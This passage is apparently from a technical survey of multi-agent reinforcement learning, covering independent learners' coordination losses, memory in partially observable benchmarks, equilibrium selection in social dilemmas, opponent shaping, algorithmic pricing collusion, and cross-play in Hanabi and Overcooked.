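Comparing IPPO with MAPPO does not show how far either is from the best joint policy. In the simplest version of the radio task, with four agents and a single decision, Wang and colleagues could find the best joint action by checking every combination. All eight algorithms they tested scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on average. The agents almost always reached an equilibrium. Some equilibria in the game were worth as little as 0.73, but the inferior ones that the agents reached were on average only 0.03 below the best. Relative overgeneralisation was possible in this task but had little effect on the scores.

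Bhustali and colleagues found larger losses when they varied how much agents' choices depended on one another. Their task is to maintain a system with four components that wear out, each looked after by one agent that can inspect it, repair it or leave it alone. The system works as long as a minimum number of components work. They compared the learners with a near-optimal plan for a single controller that has all the agents' information. The table shows how much more the best of ten training runs cost than this plan.

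| Components needed | Cost of near-optimal plan | IPPO's extra cost | MAPPO's extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 747.5 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 3 of 4 | 303.9 | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| 2 of 4 | 138.6 | 5.3% | 6.8% |
| 1 of 4 | 50.4 | 8.6% | 7.4% |

If the system needs all four components, each agent should keep its own in good condition whatever the others do. If one is enough, a repair is worth much less when a teammate is already maintaining another component, and the near-optimal plan maintains two components and lets the other two fail. The agents have to work out who should make repairs and when, without seeing one another's components.

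As in the climbing game, most of the extra cost came from agents choosing their actions separately, though some may be unavoidable for agents that cannot pool their information. When Bhustali and colleagues gave the agents everyone's information but still had them choose separately, the best run cost 6.8 per cent more than the near-optimal plan in the one-component case. Learners that chose all four actions jointly came within 1 per cent of that plan. The losses are still modest compared with those of simple maintenance rules, the best of which cost 39 per cent more than the near-optimal plan.

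### Do these benchmarks test reasoning about hidden information?

A high score on a partially observable task can suggest that agents have learned to infer what they cannot see. Tessera and colleagues tested whether 37 common scenarios reward this ability by training agents that had a recurrent memory and agents that acted only on the current observation. They counted memory as useful in a scenario if the recurrent agents earned significantly more reward and their actions depended on what they remembered.

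| Suite | Task | Scenarios where memory helped |
|---|---|---|
| MPE | simple movement and communication | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | simplified StarCraft battles | 9 of 9 |
| SMAX, newer maps | battles with more varied teams | 3 of 3 |
| MaBrax | agents control parts of one robot | 1 of 5 |
| Hanabi | cooperative card game | 0 of 1 |
| Overcooked | cooking in a shared kitchen | 0 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | cooking with hidden information | 0 of 11 |

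Memory helped in only 16 of the 37 scenarios. In the other 21, agents without memory did about as well or better, so IPPO's score there is no evidence that it can draw inferences from its history.

Some of the 21 may still be hard. In the original Overcooked, agents see the full state, so there is no reason to expect memory to help. Hanabi and Overcooked V2 hide information by design, and the recurrent agents may have failed to learn how to use their memory. In nine of the 11 Overcooked V2 layouts, they did worse than agents without memory. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that their tests measure what IPPO and MAPPO learned, and that a stronger algorithm might give different results.

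They also measured whether one agent's history helps predict a teammate's action once the teammate's own history is known, and found that it did in 26 scenarios. But an agent acts only on its own history, so the measure would always be zero with complete histories and exact calculations. The positive values must come from approximations in how the researchers represented histories or estimated the measure.

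In the StarCraft results, which are the most relevant to IPPO's reputation, memory helped on all 12 SMAX maps, so agents there gain from using their history. But a recurrent network can also use its memory to count steps, and Tessera and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Benjamin Ellis and colleagues that found many of the original SMAC maps have solutions that ignore the agents' observations. On such a map, a team can win by learning a fixed sequence of moves that works against the built-in AI. IPPO's high win rates from 2020 show that independent learners can find well-coordinated behaviour, but those win rates are weaker evidence that the agents can cope with hidden information, or with unfamiliar teammates who don't follow the same sequence.

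Where memory helped, it usually helped more than a centralised critic. In all 15 MPE and SMAX scenarios, adding memory raised the return more than adding a centralised critic did. The largest difference was in a task where one agent knows the goal and must guide another through a narrow message channel. Memory added 14.8 to the return there, compared with 1.6 for a centralised critic.

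## What do independent learners settle on when their interests partly conflict?

In mixed-motive games, independent learners can converge to an equilibrium that is bad for every agent. Such a game can have many equilibria, and an independent learner's update doesn't favour the better ones. The guarantees for average play don't rule out bad outcomes, because they only ensure convergence to coarse correlated equilibria, which can be just as bad. Game theorists use the term "equilibrium selection" for the question of which equilibrium the players reach.

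### The prisoner's dilemma

Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Both earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Suppose an agent's partner cooperates with probability $q$. Defecting earns $5q + (1 - q) = 1 + 4q$ on average and cooperating earns $3q$, so defecting earns $1 + q$ more. This difference is positive for every $q$, so an agent that accurately estimates the average payoff of each action will defect whatever its partner does. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both agents would earn three times as much if they both cooperated.

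Repeating the game can make cooperation stable, because agents can reward and punish each other. A "grim trigger" strategy cooperates until its partner defects and then defects forever. Against it, cooperating forever earns $3/(1-\gamma)$, while defecting from the start earns $5 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Cooperation is at least as good if $\gamma \ge \tfrac12$, in which case two grim trigger strategies form an equilibrium and both agents earn 3 every round. Always defecting remains an equilibrium too. The discount factor $\gamma$ can also represent the chance that the game continues. If both agents know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it and, by the same reasoning, no reason to cooperate in any earlier round.

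Independent learners tend not to learn to reciprocate because doing so helps an agent only if its partner already reciprocates. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability $q$ after the agent defects and $q + r$ after the agent cooperates. If an agent that normally defects cooperates once, it lowers its expected payoff by $1 + q$ in the current round and raises it by $4r$ in the next. Without discounting, cooperating is worthwhile only if $r > (1+q)/4$. If the partner cooperates half the time after a defection, it must therefore cooperate more than 87.5 per cent of the time after cooperation. Early in training both agents act almost at random, so $r$ is close to 0 and both learn to defect. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, note that always defecting is the only stable outcome for Q-learners that explore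 completely at random. Once both agents defect, an agent that starts reciprocating alone gains nothing, much as in the climbing game.

Joel Leibo and colleagues extended the idea in 2017 to sequential social dilemmas, in which cooperating and defecting are ways of behaving over many steps instead of single actions. An agent therefore has to judge whether its partner is cooperating by observing its behaviour over many steps.

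### Two language models trained with PPO

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of small language models on repeated games. Each model read a description of the game and the last round's actions, then replied with a single token for its action. After every 20 rounds, PPO updated each model separately to increase that model's own reward.

Their prisoner's dilemma gave rewards of 4, 3, 1 and 0. All runs ended in mutual defection, with an average reward of 1.00 for each model. The prompt did not include the round number, so the models could not choose to defect only in the last round, and reciprocity could have been stable. In another test, one model also received a count of all earlier outcomes in the episode. Both models still defected, so a lack of memory does not fully explain the result.

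In the stag hunt, agents have no incentive to exploit each other, but they may fail to coordinate. Each earns 4 if both hunt stag and 1 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter earns 0 and the hare hunter earns 3. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, and both agents prefer the first. Yet nine of ten runs ended with both agents hunting hare.

One reason learners may choose the worse equilibrium is that it is safer. According to Garrido-Merchán, noisy independent learners tend to select the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game with two actions, this is the equilibrium whose action does better against a partner who picks at random. If hare always earned 3, for example, hunting stag would be worthwhile only with a partner who did so more than 75 per cent of the time. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' version, however, stag earns $4q$ and hare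 earns $1 + 2q$ against a partner who hunts stag with probability $q$. The two are equal at $q = \tfrac12$, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. If each run had been equally likely to end either way, nine or more would have ended at hare only about 1 per cent of the time. The models' initial habits or the details of training probably favoured hare.

### Changing the training partners

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got independent learners to cooperate without changing the learning algorithm. Their agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Each agent had a recurrent network trained with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a simpler policy gradient method than PPO.

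Learners that trained only with each other ended up defecting. In the main experiment, each learner played half its episodes against another learner and half against fixed strategies generated at random. A fixed strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. These learners came to cooperate with each other, and so did learners using a second algorithm, which learns to predict the game and plans with its predictions.

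The learners did not know which kind of opponent they faced. When Weis and colleagues told them at the start of each episode, by giving them either a fixed opponent's probabilities or a signal that the opponent was a learner, cooperation collapsed again. Cooperation therefore required both varied opponents and agents that had to work out during play whom they were facing.

Weis and colleagues propose an explanation involving extortion, a kind of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extortionate player rewards its partner's cooperation just enough to make it worthwhile and keeps most of the benefit. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 7/26 after exploiting its partner, 1/2 after its partner exploits it, and never after mutual defection. Against a partner who always cooperates, it cooperates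 in 7 of every 11 rounds and earns 3.73 on average, while the partner earns 1.91. A partner who always defects soon earns only 1 per round, so the partner does better by cooperating.

An agent trained against unknown strategies learns to adapt to its opponent within an episode, which makes it open to extortion. Weis and colleagues tested each step separately. They trained an agent against fixed strategies, froze its network, and trained a new A2C agent against it. The new agent learned to exploit the frozen one, earning about 1.25 per round, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. They then trained two extortionate agents against each other, and each agent's attempts to make the other cooperate pushed both towards cooperation.

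This last step was unreliable for A2C. The agents first moved towards cooperation, but some of the five runs later fell back into mutual defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. They tuned A2C separately for each experiment and reported the best settings, so other settings may work less well. Each agent still runs a single-agent algorithm on its own history and reward, but someone has to design the mix of opponents.

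Cooperation also fell in a larger population when agents knew who their partner was. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) had 32 independent deep Q-learners play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network, where neighbours saw each other's most recent action. On randomly wired networks with an average of more than about six neighbours per agent, most runs ended with every agent defecting. Defection was less common on sparse networks with long paths between agents.

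In another experiment, Son and colleagues let agents choose their partners, which encouraged cooperation. But when agents could also see a partner's identity, mutual cooperation fell below 30 per cent of interactions, because defectors could find agents that always cooperated and avoid those that retaliated. Identity no longer made a significant difference when agents could see five or ten past actions instead of one.

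### Opponent shaping

Another approach changes the learner so that it takes into account how its behaviour affects what others learn. This is called opponent shaping. Its best-known method is learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. A LOLA agent with parameters $\theta_1$ assumes that the other agent, with parameters $\theta_2$, is about to take a gradient step of size $\beta$ on its own return. To allow for that step, it adds a second term to the ordinary policy gradient:

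$$\nabla_{\theta_1} U_1 \;+\; \beta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} U_2\big)\,\nabla_{\theta_2} U_1.$$

The matrix in brackets measures how agent 1's parameters influence agent 2's next learning step, and $\nabla_{\theta_2} U_1$ measures how changes in agent 2's parameters affect agent 1's payoff.

In matching pennies, where $U_1 = 4xy$ and $U_2 = -4xy$, LOLA's extra term is $-16\beta x$ for player 1 and $-16\beta y$ for player 2. These terms have the same effect as the quadratic penalty in the earlier example, with strength $a = 16\beta$. If $\beta$ and the step size are both 0.05, two LOLA agents spiral inwards because each update multiplies their squared distance from equilibrium by 0.9616. For ordinary learners, the factor is 1.04.

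In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA's extra term favours policies under which cooperating gives the partner a higher return. LOLA agents that train together can learn tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last action. But LOLA requires the other agent's learning rule and accounts for only one update ahead. It also relies on second derivatives, and estimates of these are noisy. When both agents use LOLA, each incorrectly models the other as an ordinary learner.

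Later methods avoid these derivatives by learning from experience how opponents change. Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), from 2022, treats each episode as one step of a larger game, and the opponent updates after each step. The shaping agent is rewarded for its total return over many steps, so it can accept lower returns early to influence what the opponent learns. A later method, SHAPER, merges M-FOS's separate inner and outer agents into one recurrent network.

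Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this idea to language models. Their shaper received a running count of past outcomes and played five 20-round episodes. Its opponent updated after each episode, while the shaper updated only after all five. The table shows average rewards per round after training.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
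| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

An independent learner that faces a shaper can end up with less than it could have guaranteed itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner could have guaranteed itself a payoff of at least 1 by always defecting. The shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply, held steady for a while, and slowly stopped cooperating altogether, while the learner kept cooperating. The learner did even worse in matching pennies, where random play would have guaranteed it an average of 0.

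Shaping helps both agents if the shaper's own reward favours an outcome that is good for both, as in the stag hunt. When Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 3 to 6, the shaper led its opponent to cooperate, and the opponent earned 2.86 per round.

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, instead designed an agent to encourage cooperation. The agent predicts how its partner will respond to each action. It then estimates the partner's return by applying its own value function with the roles reversed, and adds a multiple of that estimate to the action's value. To avoid exploitation, it also learns a hostile policy by subtracting the estimate, and switches between the cooperative and hostile policies depending on whether its partner reciprocates. One such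 agent led ordinary learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected. The agent has to observe its partner's actions, and the method so far covers only two players.

### Taking turns

Some conflicts have no single action that is fair to everyone, so agents have to take turns. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which $n$ agents compete for one prize in each episode. At each step, an agent moves towards the prize or waits. An agent that arrives alone earns 100. If several arrive together, each earns a small share, and if all arrive together, nobody earns anything.

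Papadopoulos and colleagues trained independent Q-learners and compared them with agents that acted at random. The Q-learners often scored above 0.9 on a common measure of fairness, the lowest total reward divided by the highest. But that measure ignores the order of wins and leaves out any agent that earned nothing, so they also scored every run of $n$ consecutive episodes. One of their measures multiplies the number of episodes that had a single winner by the number of different agents that reached the prize, then divides by $n^2$, so that perfect turn-taking scores 1.

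When three agents could observe only everyone's positions, Q-learners scored 0.20 and random agents scored 0.55. Deep Q-learning did no better. If one agent had won every time, the score would have been 0.33, so the learners must also have collided often. On the main measure, which penalises ties as well as repeated winners, Q-learners scored between 34 and 74 per cent below random play across the settings tested.

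Part of this failure comes from the experimental design. Every episode starts from the same positions, so agents that observe only positions and follow fixed deterministic policies must repeat the same outcome, while random agents vary the winner. When the learners could also see who had won the previous episode, they had enough information for a simple rotation, but they still scored 76 per cent below random play with five agents and 10 per cent below with ten, on the measure described above. Their individual rewards did not favour rotation over other efficient arrangements, such as one agent always winning.

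### Q-learners that keep prices high

Pricing experiments give the opposite result from most prisoner's dilemma experiments. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates two firms whose prices are set by independent Q-learners. Each firm has a unit cost of 1, chooses among 15 prices, and sees both firms' last prices. Customers favour the cheaper product but do not all switch to it.

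The one-period equilibrium price is about 1.47, and the monopoly price, which maximises joint profit, is about 1.93. Each firm earns about 0.22 per period at the equilibrium price and about 0.34 at the monopoly price. But a firm that cuts its price to 1.65 while its rival charges the monopoly price earns 0.41, leaving the rival with 0.19. The firms therefore face a repeated prisoner's dilemma with many intermediate prices.

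Each learner started by exploring at random and gradually explored less. With typical settings, the policies took about 850,000 periods to settle. The firms' profits were then 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, depending on the learning rate and the amount of exploration. Prices also stayed high with three or four firms, although the effect was weaker.

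Calvano and colleagues reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that firms sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts. To test for punishment, they forced one firm to cut its price for one period. The other firm cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. The profit gain fell to 16 per cent when the firms gave little weight to future profits (a discount factor of 0.35), and it was also small when they had no memory. Both results fit the punishment explanation. With extensive exploration, about half of the runs ended with each firm playing a best response along the path of play, and firms that did not play a best response lost little profit as a result.

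### Collusion or incomplete learning?

High rewards can also come from inaccurate estimates. Suppose two Q-learners play the original prisoner's dilemma with no memory and care only about the current reward. Their initial estimates are the average payoffs against a random partner, which are 1.5 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. Both therefore defect and earn 1. If each update moves the estimate for the chosen action a tenth of the way to the latest reward, the estimate for defecting falls below 1.5 after 14 rounds. Both agents then switch to cooperation together and earn 3. Their estimate for defecting stays just below 1.5 because they no longer try it. An agent would need about six exploratory defections, each earning 5, before defecting looked better again. If exploration has nearly stopped, they keep cooperating, even though neither can punish a defection without memory.

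If the agents instead updated their estimates for both actions after every round, using what each would have earned, defecting would look better and cooperation would collapse. John Asker and colleagues found the same in pricing, where short-sighted algorithms set competitive prices when they learn from the profits they would have made at other prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also cites work that attributes high prices to insufficient exploration or to the learning rule itself. Timing also matters. If only one agent in the example switches to cooperation, it earns 0 while its partner earns 5, which pushes both back towards defection. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) argues that high prices in these experiments depend on firms updating at the same time, which is unrealistic in most markets.

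These explanations don't fully account for Calvano and colleagues' results, since the learners earned much lower profits without memory or concern for the future. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) therefore examined the learned strategies directly. They trained 1,024 pairs in the same market, froze the policies, and reproduced the main findings. Prices were high, rivals responded to a forced price cut, and a one-period cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs.

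Other tests suggested that this response was not designed to deter cheating. In 960 pairs, forcing one firm to raise its price to the monopoly level also triggered a price drop. Once two policies with one-period memory are frozen, the current prices fully determine the next ones. In 89 per cent of pairs, all 225 possible starting points led to the same final price or cycle of prices. Prices in those pairs return after any disturbance, so their return alone is not evidence of a punishment strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested agents against a grim trigger opponent that began by cooperating. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the agents undercut it, setting off permanent punishment.

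Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated an exact best response to each frozen policy. Switching to it would have raised a firm's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average, and both firms were already playing best responses in only one of the 1,024 pairs. This is hard to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' finding of equilibrium in about half of their runs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe the earlier test considered only one-step deviations, whereas theirs allows a firm to keep deviating. Their training also differed, but when they trained five pairs until the policies stopped changing, as in the original study, the average gain from switching was still 10.4 per cent. The firms had stopped exploring before they learned the more profitable responses.

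Some independent learners reach cooperative equilibria. Bertrand and colleagues proved this for Q-learners that share one table of estimates and remember the last round. If the initial estimates are suitably optimistic, the agents start by always defecting, but their estimate of defection's value falls as they do so, and they try cooperation together. They settle on a strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both agents chose the same action last time and defects otherwise. The shared table helps because, apart from exploration, both agents change their behaviour at once.

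Pavlov is an equilibrium only if the discount factor exceeds the ratio of the gain from exploiting a cooperator to the loss from one round of mutual defection. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, this threshold is $(4-3)/(3-1) = 0.5$. With 5, 3, 1 and 0, it is 1, so Pavlov is never an equilibrium under discounting. In pricing, *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that in some runs, algorithms more advanced than Q-learning reached collusive strategies that were best responses to each other, and did so much faster than Q-learning.

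Real markets provide evidence of higher prices but not of how they arise. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects*, profit margins at German petrol stations rose where both firms in a local market adopted pricing software, but not where only one did. Calvano and colleagues point out that firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works.

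## Why do agents trained together fail against new partners and opponents?

Most of the pricing agents undercut a grim trigger opponent, a type they had never faced in training. Independent learners have this weakness in every kind of game, because an agent learns only from the situations that it and the agents it trains with produce together.

The policy gradient makes this explicit. Without discounting, the slope of agent $i$'s return with respect to its own policy is

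$$\nabla U_i(\pi) = \sum_{h_i} P(h_i \mid \pi) \sum_{a_i} \nabla \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\; Q_i^{\pi}(h_i, a_i),$$

where $P(h_i \mid \pi)$ is the probability that play reaches history $h_i$, and $Q_i^{\pi}(h_i, a_i)$ is the expected return from taking action $a_i$ there. If the other agents never do what leads to a history, its probability is zero and it has no effect on the update. The network still gives action probabilities for that history, but only as a by-product of what it learned elsewhere.

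Training return cannot reveal that agents will fail against new partners or opponents, because it is averaged over the histories those agents produce together in training. Win rates in self-play are even less informative. In a symmetric zero-sum game without draws, any policy, weak or strong, wins half its games on average against a copy of itself.

Agents trained together fail against new opponents and with new partners for different reasons. In a two-player zero-sum game, an exact equilibrium policy is safe against any opponent, so heavy losses to a new one mean that training fell short of equilibrium. When agents share a reward, two teams can each learn an optimal joint policy and still fail after swapping members. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) illustrates the difference with two small games. In the zero-sum game, an agent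 picks the branch that guarantees it 3, and gets 7 if its opponent makes a mistake. In the shared-reward game, it aims for a joint reward of 8, but gets 1 if its partner makes a mistake.

### Matched pairs and mixed pairs

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a direct test called joint-policy correlation. They trained the same pair of independent learners several times, changing only the random seed. Player 1 from each run then played with player 2 from each run. If $\bar D$ is the average combined return of matched pairs, which trained together, and $\bar O$ is the average for mixed pairs, the proportional loss is

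$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}.$$

If matched pairs score 20 and mixed pairs 12, for example, the loss is $8/20 = 0.4$.

The experiments used three games on a grid, where each agent sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. In laser tag, an agent scores a point by hitting the other twice with a light beam. The agent that was hit returns to a starting position but loses no points. In gathering, the agents collect apples that grow back. In pathfind, both agents score when both have reached their destinations.

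| Game and map | Matched pairs | Mixed pairs | Proportional loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 0.34 |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 0.61 |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 0.72 |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.003 |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 0.02 |

(For small3, the paper reports a loss of 0.625, but its own averages give 0.607.)

The loss in laser tag grew as the maps got larger and the agents saw less of them. There was almost no loss in gathering and pathfind, presumably because the agents there do not need to coordinate. A new partner is therefore a problem only when the best action depends on what the partner does.

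Training against a mixture of policies, using a parallel version of PSRO, reduced the losses in laser tag to 0.06, 0.08 and 0.15. On the largest map, mixed pairs scored almost three times as much as before (15.90), while matched pairs scored slightly less than before (18.72).

The measure suits games in which the players' combined return can vary. In a zero-sum game, every pair's combined return is zero, so the measure can't show a difference between pairs.

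### Arbitrary conventions

Researchers now usually call this kind of test cross-play. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain poor cross-play with a game in which two strangers each pick one of ten levers. If they pick the same lever, the reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pick different levers, they get nothing.

A pair trained by self-play settles on one of the nine better levers and earns 1. Which one depends on chance early in training, so agents from two separate runs agree only one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. Picking the tenth lever would earn 0.9 with anyone who reasons the same way, but self-play agents learn to avoid it because they can earn 1 with their training partner. The chosen lever is an arbitrary convention that works only if the partner follows it too.

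Designing agents that work with strangers at the first meeting is called zero-shot coordination. Hu and colleagues' method for it, Other-Play, uses the symmetries of the game, which are ways of relabelling states, observations and actions that leave the game unchanged. The agent trains with a partner whose policy $\pi_2$ undergoes a random relabelling $\phi$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\big].$$

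In the lever game, $\phi$ shuffles the nine equal levers. A policy that always picks the third lever then earns 1/9 on average, while one that picks the tenth still earns 0.9, so Other-Play selects the tenth.

Hu and colleagues tested this on the card game Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players can use a limited supply of hints to tell a partner which cards have a certain colour or number. A perfect score is 25. The basic learner was the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the best reinforcement learning method for the game. For each version of the learner, the researchers trained 12 agents, using three seeds for each of four network designs, and tested every pair over 10,000 games.

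| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Agents trained with SAD alone scored nearly perfectly in self-play but lost 89 per cent of that score with unfamiliar partners. In one pair, an agent hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second card. Training the agents to also predict whether a card is playable or safe to discard helped, probably because it made them rely more on the literal meaning of hints.

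Other-Play shuffles the colours in Hanabi, which removes conventions about particular colours but leaves others. For example, one agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that shuffling does not change. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) uses a two-round lever game to show that separate runs of Other-Play can choose incompatible policies. If two agents match in the first round, "both repeat" and "both switch" are equally good rules for the second. Relabelling the levers does not turn one rule into the other, so one run may learn to repeat and another to switch.

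Other-Play also requires a list of the symmetries in advance. According to *OvercookedV2* (2025), the symmetries in that cooking benchmark depend on each kitchen's layout, so no single list works for every kitchen.

### Playing with people

Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play Hanabi with two bots, one trained by self-play and the other with Other-Play. People scored 9.15 on average with the self-play bot and 15.75 with the Other-Play bot. They lost all their lives in 85 per cent of games with the self-play bot and 45 per cent with the Other-Play bot. The self-play bot was a poor partner for people even though it had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed.

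Carroll and colleagues ran a larger test in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it on a plate for 20 points. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so hidden information cannot explain a failure to coordinate. The researchers trained one agent by self-play with PPO, one in a population of learning agents, and one with a model that imitated human players. They recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, then used half of the games to train the imitation model and the other half to train a separate simulated human for testing.

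Sixty people then played in five kitchens, each with one of the three kinds of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two agents in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two kitchens. Its overall advantage over each of the other agents was statistically significant.

In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot, so they waited for a soup from it while their partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction during each part of the task, and kept bumping into their human partner until the person gave way. People learned to work around these habits, which may be why the self-play agents did less badly with them than with the simulated human, which could not adapt.

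The agent trained with the human model may have done better only because its partner behaved more randomly and led it into more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues consider this unlikely, since population training also varies the partners and did not help much. But all the agents in the population learned in the same way, so their behavior may not have varied enough.

### Preventing conventions with an entropy bonus

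A larger entropy bonus can also remove conventions, without requiring different training partners or knowledge of the symmetries. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary IPPO on Hanabi with different entropy bonuses. Raising the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the two-player cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, while the self-play score barely changed, from 24.51 to 24.48. With four players, cross-play rose from 0.31 to 24.10. After training, the agents always took their most probable action, which avoided most of the loss in score from learning a more random policy.

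A small game from the same paper explains the effect. Two agents choose among three actions and receive the same reward:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| B | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Both play A" and "both play B" are equally good conventions, but an agent that follows one earns −2 with a partner that follows the other. Suppose an agent's partner plays A more often than B by a small margin $d$. Action A is then worth $4d$ more than B to the agent. Without an entropy bonus, the agent shifts towards A, which gives its partner a reason to shift too, so a tiny accidental difference grows into a convention.

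Suppose an agent's partner plays A with probability $d$ more than B. With an entropy bonus of strength $\alpha$, an agent that plays A and B with probability about $p$ each responds with a margin of about $4pd/\alpha$ between them. At $\alpha = 1$, $p$ is about 0.27, so each response makes the margin 8 per cent larger. At $\alpha = 1.2$, $p$ is about 0.28, so each response makes the margin 7 per cent smaller until it disappears. Every run then ends with the same policy, which plays C 44 per cent of the time. If the agent always takes its most probable action, it plays C and earns 1 with any partner.

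Forkel and colleagues proved that in every shared-reward game, exact policy gradient reaches the same policy from any starting point if regularization is strong enough. The proof assumes that the policy has a separate entry for every history and that the steps are infinitely small. The resulting policy respects all the game's symmetries. An earlier version of the theorem also covered noisy steps of finite size, but they withdrew that part after finding an error in its proof.

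The entropy needed to prevent conventions can be too high for the agents to learn anything useful. In one example, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob guesses which it is, earning them 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal by turning a light on or off, which only works with a convention, or show Bob the animal at a penalty of 8. Either player can also stop the game for a reward of 1. Showing the animal and guessing correctly earns 2, the best result possible without a convention. But with enough entropy to prevent conventions, Bob guesses too unreliably for showing the animal to be worthwhile, and Alice learns to stop the game. Forkel and colleagues saw a similar failure in the cooperative card game Yokai, where self-play and cross-play scores matched only when the agents could barely play.

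### Agreement between runs is not agreement with people

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) tested Hanabi agents with more varied partners. Some were bots from *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), which trained them to imitate people using more than 100,000 human games and then improved them with reinforcement learning. Another bot followed a written set of conventions that many human players use. A team that lost all its lives scored 0 in this test, whereas Hu and colleagues let such teams keep their points.

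| Agent | Self-play | Other seeds | Human-imitating bots | Convention-following bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| IPPO, high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Code written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| High-entropy IPPO guided by code | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Agents trained with high-entropy IPPO from different seeds were almost perfectly compatible with each other, but they did no better than ordinary IPPO agents when paired with the human-imitating bots. The high-entropy runs had all converged on the same way of playing, which differed from how humans play. Off-belief learning, which interprets a partner's past actions as if a fixed reference policy had chosen them, did much better with those bots but not with the bot that followed written conventions.

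The last two rows use language models. In the fourth, the model wrote a policy as a program and improved it by running games between copies of it. The model had no examples of other partners, but it was instructed to write a policy that would work with independently written policies. In the fifth, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program from a description of the human conventions. An IPPO agent then trained by self-play with an added term that pulled its actions towards the program's. This agent kept the high self-play score of a neural network and played better with the convention-following bot than two copies of that bot did together (21.05).

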